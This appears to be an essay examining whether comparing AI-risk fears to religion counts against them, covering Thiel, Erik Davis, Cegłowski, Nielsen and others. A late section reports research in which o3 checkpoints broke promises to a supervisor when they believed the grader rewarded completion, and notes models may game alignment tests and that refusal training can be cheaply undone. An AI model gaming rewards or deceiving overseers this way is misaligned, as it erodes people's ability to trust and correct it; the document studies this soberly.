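### Thiel's Antichrist

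Davis (2025) opened *God is a Fiery Accelerant* by describing an essay he had wanted to write but could not. He had expected Donald Trump's coalition to split, because conservative Christians defend fixed limits on human conduct while Silicon Valley's libertarians enjoy breaking them. "But I was wrong," he wrote. Some on both sides were coming together in a Christian transhumanism, and he named Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor and co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, as its power broker.

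Davis traced Thiel's thinking to René Girard, a Catholic theorist who taught at Stanford. Girard held that people learn what to want by watching one another, which leads to envy and rivalry, and that societies have relieved the tension by destroying a scapegoat. In his account, Christ, the innocent scapegoat who is also God, offers a way out because people can look to him instead of their neighbours. Thiel sees business competition as the same kind of pointless rivalry, whereas a monopoly is free to invent things, and he believes invention serves God's plan for history. In 2015 he wrote of "building the kingdom of heaven today, here on Earth". In 2024 he told a Christian gathering of technologists that any Christian critique of transhumanists should be that "they don't go far enough", because they would transform the body but not the soul.

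Thiel fits Noble's thesis much better than the AI researchers Noble discussed, most of whom were unbelievers, because he openly gives a Christian reason for speeding up technology. But he is an investor, and his beliefs are weak evidence of what the engineers he pays believe.

He also fears the Antichrist, whom he pictures as a charismatic ruler promising "peace and safety" through a world government that regulates technology. In interviews he ranked this danger alongside runaway AI, nuclear war and climate disaster. Davis thought the fear of such a government was legitimate, and admitted that in his darkest hours he suspected only an oppressive regime could save humanity from catastrophe. But because the political left and the Greens were in tatters around the world, he found it "bonkers" to consider the Antichrist as likely, or even as worrying, as nuclear weapons or "apeshit AI". Davis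 gave no reason for thinking runaway AI likely.

Davis noticed that Thiel, who worried about a "gigantic surveillance state", had helped to found Palantir, which supplies surveillance data services to governments. He suggested that religious stories let people acknowledge the harm in their own business while blaming it on someone else. This is a guess about Thiel's psychology. Even if it is correct, it would not make Thiel wrong about world government, a question Davis had rightly judged separately.

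Thiel has since developed the idea. According to Fortune (2026), he gave four private lectures on it in San Francisco in September 2025, repeated them near the Vatican the following March, and has co-written two essays for *First Things*. He argues that the Antichrist might have looked like a mad scientist in earlier centuries but no longer does. If the danger now comes from people who restrain technology in the name of safety, anyone who wants to slow AI down, as Davis does, might appear to be on the Antichrist's side.

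### What a human being is

In *Existential*, Davis (2026) returned to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk after noticing how loosely people now use the term. A *Guardian* columnist, for instance, had called cosmetic surgery an "existential threat" to acting because stiff faces cannot show small emotions.

Davis found this partly silly, but he also took it seriously. Since the term covers lost potential as well as extinction, somebody has to decide which parts of being human are essential. People might reasonably choose love between human beings, the student essay or unedited DNA. Transhumanists like to quote the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola, who wrote that Adam had no fixed nature and could shape his own. Davis partly accepted this view, but he objected that art, religion and philosophy used to explore what people might become, while companies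 increasingly decide this by building one possibility and shutting off others.

The argument works well for lost potential, because nobody can measure a loss without some idea of what was valuable. It applies much less to extinction, since people who disagree completely about human nature can still agree that an AI system should not kill everyone. Davis also described the AI that Bostrom feared as "malevolent", but the paperclip problem does not involve malice, and Davis's earlier example of the golem illustrated it better.

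He then used "existential" in its older sense, for the dread of confronting such questions. He had planned to discuss Sartre, Kierkegaard and the Beats, but decided that readers could get "a reasonable facsimile" from a language model, and he "didn't have the heart" to write it himself. After forty years as a writer, he no longer knew what the work meant. He considered suspending the newsletter but has posted several more pieces since. The harm he describes here, to the trust between writers and readers, is already happening, whereas most arguments about existential risk concern systems that do not yet exist.

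### Criticising the builders, fearing the machines

Davis finds something close to religious faith among the people who build AI, and he also thinks that what they are building may be catastrophic. He considers this faith part of the danger, because a developer who believes that machines will inevitably absorb or replace humanity has little reason to slow down. His alarm about AI was new in 2023, but he had criticized fatalism at least as early as 1999, in an interview with Mars Hill Audio.

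Geraci could describe Apocalyptic AI without deciding whether its predictions were plausible, but Davis cannot be so neutral, because the beliefs of AI's builders matter much less if the technology is harmless. He also applied the religious comparison to himself. In the April 2023 essay he confessed to "a prophetic pressure to spread the ill gospel", but he did not treat his resemblance to a prophet as a reason to be less alarmed.

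Davis never says how much of the danger would remain if the people building AI were sober and secular. Many people who worry about AI would say nearly all of it, because they think nobody knows how to give a very capable system the right goals. On that view, changing the culture of San Francisco would help only if it gave people more time to solve this technical problem.

Davis has also remained curious about dangerous ideas despite his fear. In *Still Expanding Those Minds*, Davis (2026) recommended an article on Nick Land, who imagines technological capitalism ending in an artificial superintelligence indifferent to human concerns. Davis called Land "nutty and toxic" and also "a real philosopher".

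### Klein and Doyle

Klein interviewed Davis on 2 May 2023, three weeks after the first essay. The notes to The New York Times' *The Culture Creating A.I. Is Weird. Here's Why That Matters* list both April essays and Altman's "The Merge". Klein drew on Davis's argument about the present. They discussed why people turn to myth to explain new technologies and why developers keep building something they think may destroy humanity. According to the notes, they would also discuss how Silicon Valley's culture "has altered the trajectory" of AI, which is close to the question Davis had called impossible to answer. Klein was not an independent source, since Davis had quoted him repeatedly in the first essay, including his remark that the developers' culture is "weirder than most folks can imagine".

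In an essay published in UnHerd that August, Rob Doyle used the 1998 book to reach a very different conclusion about AI. He was mainly interested in the revival of astrology, occultism and psychedelics, which he thought Davis had understood early. His one comment on AI was that people are ready to project sentience and malign will onto a technology that "can never possess such qualities".

The remark about projection is faithful to *TechGnosis*, but Doyle added the word "never." People can project feelings onto a machine whether or not it has any, so their projection doesn't show what machines will be capable of. By then Davis had also spent months worrying about the opaque goals of AI systems. When he discussed the essay in October, he did not mention the line about AI, but he counted among Doyle's "most satisfying observations" the point that the book still works partly because Davis never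 shared the techno-utopianism of the nineties ("I sipped the Kool-Aid, but did not quaff").

### The argument and the word

Scholars of religion know Davis well. Harvard's Center for the Study of World Religions hosted *Techgnosis Today*, an event on his book *TechGnosis*. The organisers proposed to discuss how "techgnostic themes" inform "our era of AI". They also applied the term "techgnostic" to political polarisation, the hypothesis that the world is a simulation, and witches on Instagram. On the Center's podcast *Pop Apocalypse* (2024), the postdoctoral fellow Matthew Dillon talked with Davis about psychedelics, California and the academic study of "the weird". These invitations are a sign of respect, but they do not apply his theory of media to a new case.

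Ali did use Davis's specific claim about Joachim of Fiore and progress, but that claim concerns historical descent and has little to do with Davis's usual argument about new media.

The related word "cybergnosis," which Aupers and Houtman used in 2004 and Martinjak in 2025, depends even less on that argument. A scholar can describe a wish to escape the body through computers without a theory of how media change the self.

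Recent essays on AI as religion often start from Noble or Geraci rather than Davis. Thelot begins with Geraci, while the essay on the Social Science Research Council forum takes up Noble's religion of technology. It also compares the current excitement about AI to the Second Great Awakening, a wave of Protestant revivals in the nineteenth-century United States, and criticizes chatbots for their water use, land use and carbon emissions. Noble and Geraci are probably easier to build on because each has a thesis about technology or AI that a later author can state in a sentence and dispute. Davis's best-known book barely discusses AI, and he has published his thoughts on the subject mainly in a newsletter that also carries concert recommendations and notices for meditation retreats.

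## Does resemblance to religion count against arguments for AI risk?

Some writers conclude that fears of AI deserve less attention because they resemble religion. In the 2026 essay that starts from Geraci's work, Thelot finds the same six-stage plot in religious prophecy and the usual story about superintelligence. It runs from a fallen world through prophecy, tribulation and mortal danger to rescue and utopia, and in the AI version the researcher who solves alignment plays the divine rescuer. Thelot concludes that policymakers can worry less about warnings of an AI catastrophe, and reads the warnings mainly as a sign of "repressed ancient anxieties". Thelot summarises Nick Bostrom's argument that a superintelligent system might escape human control but does not dispute any step of it, so the conclusion rests only on the resemblance.

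J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen, who study religion at the University of Toronto, make a more limited claim in *Digital intervention*, their introduction to the Social Science Research Council forum in The Immanent Frame. They think the alignment question is "artificially narrowed" because it ignores how much people disagree about human values. They also think the image of a barely controllable robot God draws attention away from the growing power of corporations. This complaint about priorities could be right even if AI is extremely dangerous.

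The philosopher Émile Torres argues strongly for the comparison with religion but still believes that AI is dangerous. Torres left evangelical Christianity for transhumanism and later left that as well. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism. In May 2026 Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* reported Torres's view that these movements together form a "secular religion" that includes both people who long for superintelligence and people who dread it. Torres thinks that even the best outcome of the race to build superintelligence would leave humanity "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated".

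In the same article, Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, compared the two camps to quarrelling denominations. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community that Torres criticises, objected that grouping them together hides a disagreement about facts. The investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone. Showing that both sides use religious imagery would not help decide which is right.

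### Where the belief comes from

A sceptic can argue better from the resemblance by claiming that people would believe in an AI apocalypse whether or not one was coming. Epstein suggests a mechanism in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, adapted from his book *Tech Agnostic*. He thinks technologists repeat religious patterns because humans evolved those patterns to cope with anxiety about life, death and the future. One of his examples is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from the rationalist forum LessWrong in which a future AI tortures everyone who failed to help create it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, eventually banned the topic because he thought it had psychologically harmed some readers.

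If anxiety produces such beliefs regardless of the facts, the number of clever people who hold them is poor evidence that they are true. But concluding that the beliefs are therefore false would be the genetic fallacy, because the arguments for them might still be good. Sceptics' arguments should likewise be judged separately from their origins. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs three arguments against taking the risk seriously and treats who made them as "of little or no relevance".

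Epstein's mechanism also explains the hopes better than the fears. Someone who is afraid of dying has an obvious motive to believe in mind uploading, but much less motive to believe that a machine will soon kill everyone.

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, offered a subtler version in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb and published on his site Idle Words. In his twenties, he listened to a late-night radio show about conspiracies while driving home through Vermont, and sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He concluded that he was very easy to persuade. Arguments for AI risk gave him the same feeling, and he wondered whether something about very clever people makes them vulnerable to "religious conversion" on the subject.

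In a talk, Cegłowski distinguished an inside view, which examines an argument on its merits, from an outside view, which considers who is making it and how they behave. In his example, people in funny robes come to the door with an irrefutable case that a UFO is on its way, and someone taking the outside view would still conclude that they belonged to a cult. He called belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0", a "clever hack" that lets atheists build a God instead of starting with belief in one. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk almost ten years later.

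This argument avoids the genetic fallacy because Cegłowski was doubting his own ability to judge the case for AI risk rather than declaring it false. Such doubt is sensible for someone without the time or training to check the case, but not everyone can leave it unchecked, since somebody has to find out whether it is right. Cegłowski also gave eleven objections to the substance of the case. One was that Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, could not talk his cat into a carrier, so a disembodied AI might not be able to make people do what it wanted.

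Matthew Graves replied for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). He wrote that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to deal with the cat. He accepted that looking like a crank counts against a person, but thought it should count for little once you have heard the person's arguments. Medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, he argued, and to tell them apart "you have to look at the arguments and the results".

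Graves also proposed that a useful argument should work better against false claims than against true ones. An insult works equally well against a clown who says that 2+2=4 and a clown who says that 2+2=5, but a proof that the sum implies 0=1 works only against the second. Calling a belief religious is too much like the insult to meet this standard.

The test is good, but it assumes that listeners can distinguish a sound argument from a merely persuasive one, and Cegłowski doubted that they can. Graves's case relied partly on the premise that AI could improve itself with "doubling times closer to weeks than to years". Nobody could check that premise in 2017, so a cautious reader had some reason to stay with the outside view.

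### Two hundred failed predictions

Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of apocalyptic events, most of them related to Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Predictions that the world would have ended by now were wrong, which is some reason to doubt a new one.

How poor it is depends on what one compares it with. Cegłowski began his talk with a better comparison than the UFO cult: the question, raised in 1945, of whether the first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire. The fear was apocalyptic and mistaken, but the physicists at Los Alamos found that it was mistaken by calculating whether the reaction could sustain itself. If they had dismissed the idea because it sounded like the Book of Revelation, they would have reached the same answer even if the atmosphere had been about to burn.

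Cegłowski argued that the physicists could trust their calculation because they understood the laws involved fairly well, while nobody understands minds that well. But this is a reason to be uncertain about AI, and uncertainty is not reassuring when the possible harm is so large.

Graves preferred to compare AI with flight. Many people had wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. A sceptic can fairly reply that Graves picked a famous success in hindsight. Failed predictions of doom do justify a low starting estimate of the risk, but they are weaker evidence against human extinction than their number suggests, because nobody would be around to record a correct one.

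An example with invented numbers shows how much an apocalyptic tone should affect whether we believe a warning. Suppose that people issue 1,000 warnings of catastrophe and that 100 of the dangers, or 10 percent, are real. Suppose also that 90 percent of the warnings about real dangers sound apocalyptic, as do 95 percent of the false warnings. Then 90 real and 855 false warnings sound apocalyptic. If a warning sounds apocalyptic, the chance that the danger is real is therefore 90 in 945, or about 9.5 percent, which is barely below the original 10 percent.

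If warnings instead sound apocalyptic in only 30 percent of real cases and 90 percent of false ones, there are 30 real apocalyptic-sounding warnings to 810 false ones, and the estimate falls to about 3.6 percent. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds are the starting odds (here 1 to 9) multiplied by the first percentage divided by the second. How far the estimate falls therefore depends on how much more often false warnings sound apocalyptic than real ones do.

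Thelot's list doesn't help with this because it includes no real dangers. For a danger of extinction, the first pair of numbers is probably closer to the truth, since even a sober warning would have to mention mass death and urge people to act in time. But a real danger doesn't require an exact date, a chosen few who survive or a paradise afterwards, so a warning that includes these deserves more suspicion.

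A sceptic also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Someone who starts at 10 percent because apocalyptic predictions have usually failed has already taken the resemblance to religion into account and should not lower the estimate again because of it.

### Who gains from the story

The remaining suspicion is that the story of an all-powerful AI serves the people who sell AI. Scott and Klassen think religious language about technology works as marketing and helps the "barons of digital capitalism" present their power as inevitable. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that institutes studying AI's hazards help the industry spread speculation about what AI can do. Konstantinou, in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, reports two similar criticisms of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Adam Becker called the pair "useful idiots", and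 Gary Marcus thought they were probably strengthening AI companies by accident.

A claim can be true even when it serves the interests of the person making it. Smoke alarm manufacturers profit from the fear of fire, but house fires are a real danger. An interest is a good reason to check a claim, especially when the person making it is also the only source of evidence for it. In this case the interests also conflict, because Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on frontier AI research, which would be disastrous for the companies doing it.

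The physicist Michael Nielsen accepts much of the criticism of the AI industry and is still very worried about AI. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) calls it "too glib" to explain such worry by self-interest, since many worried people have given up fortunes to do merely well-paid safety work. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.) But he also thinks AI companies manufacture the belief that alignment is what matters most. Training with human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely successful product, and its success helped start a race to build more powerful systems. He fears that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction more likely. One can therefore share Scott and Klassen's complaint about alignment and still take extinction very seriously.

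Nielsen argues that AI could be dangerous even if it stays under human control. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity. In his main scenario, a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligent system for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. People with such aims exist. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo recruited more than 10,000 members, and its leaders made nerve gas to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted.

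A company can train its AI to refuse such requests, but others can undo that training. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make an openly available model much more helpful to someone trying to obtain pandemic agents. And an AI that discovers useful truths about biology will inevitably discover related dangerous ones.

In Nielsen's scenario, the AI obeys its user, no heaven follows the disaster, and only the user holds apocalyptic beliefs. Comparing AI to a God who judges mankind therefore doesn't answer Nielsen's argument. A critic would do better to ask whether a recipe for ruin exists, which nobody knows, or whether governments could control the laboratory equipment needed to make it. Nielsen admits that the case rests partly on toy models and that thoughtful people disagree about how much weight to give them.

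Konstantinou's review is a good example of criticism that addresses the argument itself. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI with almost any goal to seek power, since power is useful for almost anything. Konstantinou replies that wanting to cross the street does not compel him to conquer the city, even if conquering it would make crossing slightly easier. This objection would be just as fair if Yudkowsky's writing never sounded religious. Konstantinou doesn't think it justifies dismissing the danger. He himself worries that companies will succeed in aligning very powerful systems with the interests of a few executives, investors and military leaders.

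### What direct evidence looks like

In 2016 Cegłowski compared AI risk to string theory because it was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Andreessen has made a similar complaint. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his reasoning into premises, one of which is that claims without testable hypotheses are "unfalsifiable religious speculation". The complaint was reasonable for much of the debate in 2016, but researchers can now test some of the debate's premises.

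One argument for AI risk is that training may give a system a different aim from the one its developers intended. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might learn to do what the developers want, or it might learn to do whatever scores highly. Nobody can tell which from its behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

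Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two possibilities in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which they had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and completing the work.

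They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40 and 24 percent. Further training had apparently made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought would score well.

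Breaking a promise in a coding test is very different from killing people, and the versions tested lacked the safety training that companies give to products. But if the two copies had behaved alike, the result would have counted against the worry, so at least this part of the argument is falsifiable. With the invented numbers used earlier, a result three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not would raise an estimate of 10 percent to 25 percent. Nobody knows the true ratio for this experiment, but people can debate it by discussing how models learn.

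Direct evidence can also be reassuring. In its August 2026 *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued from eight claims that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. One claim was that the models probably had no strong hidden capabilities. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that the company had nevertheless raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

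Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not redact anything.

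METR had much more evidence for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, because Anthropic gave it extensive non-public data. METR agreed with the company that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. But it also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, so the low-risk finding may not hold if the models keep improving.

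These methods are immature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on alignment tests. The o3 experiment is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Better tests and more access to the companies' models could reduce these problems, but finding more parallels with Revelation would not.

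### Whether the charge fits Davis, Noble or Geraci

The charge that a religious reading dismisses the arguments for AI risk without answering them fits Thelot well. It fits Scott and Klassen in part, because they set the alignment question aside without showing that it has a comforting answer. It is unfair to Torres, who accepts the danger, and to Cegłowski, who argued about the substance at length.

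Geraci never judged whether the predictions he studied were plausible, so he neither answered nor dismissed the arguments for them. Thelot cites Geraci's 2008 article in arguing for a conclusion about policy, but the article describes what people believe, and that description cannot support the conclusion.

Noble is more open to this charge, because he treated the hopes of AI researchers as religious reveries and was much more interested in where they came from than in whether they could come true. But he was attacking promises of deliverance, and he thought technology could threaten human survival, so anyone who uses his work to dismiss a warning about AI reverses his argument. The charge is strongest on nuclear weapons, because he described a well-founded fear of them as a revival of apocalyptic thinking.

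None of the critics discussed here makes the charge against Davis by name. It would fit poorly with his essays since 2023, in which he is openly frightened of AI. *TechGnosis* is more vulnerable to the charge, because Davis set aside whether the beliefs he described there were true, but the book barely discussed AI. A fairer complaint is that he told his readers how alarmed he was but left them to find the arguments elsewhere.
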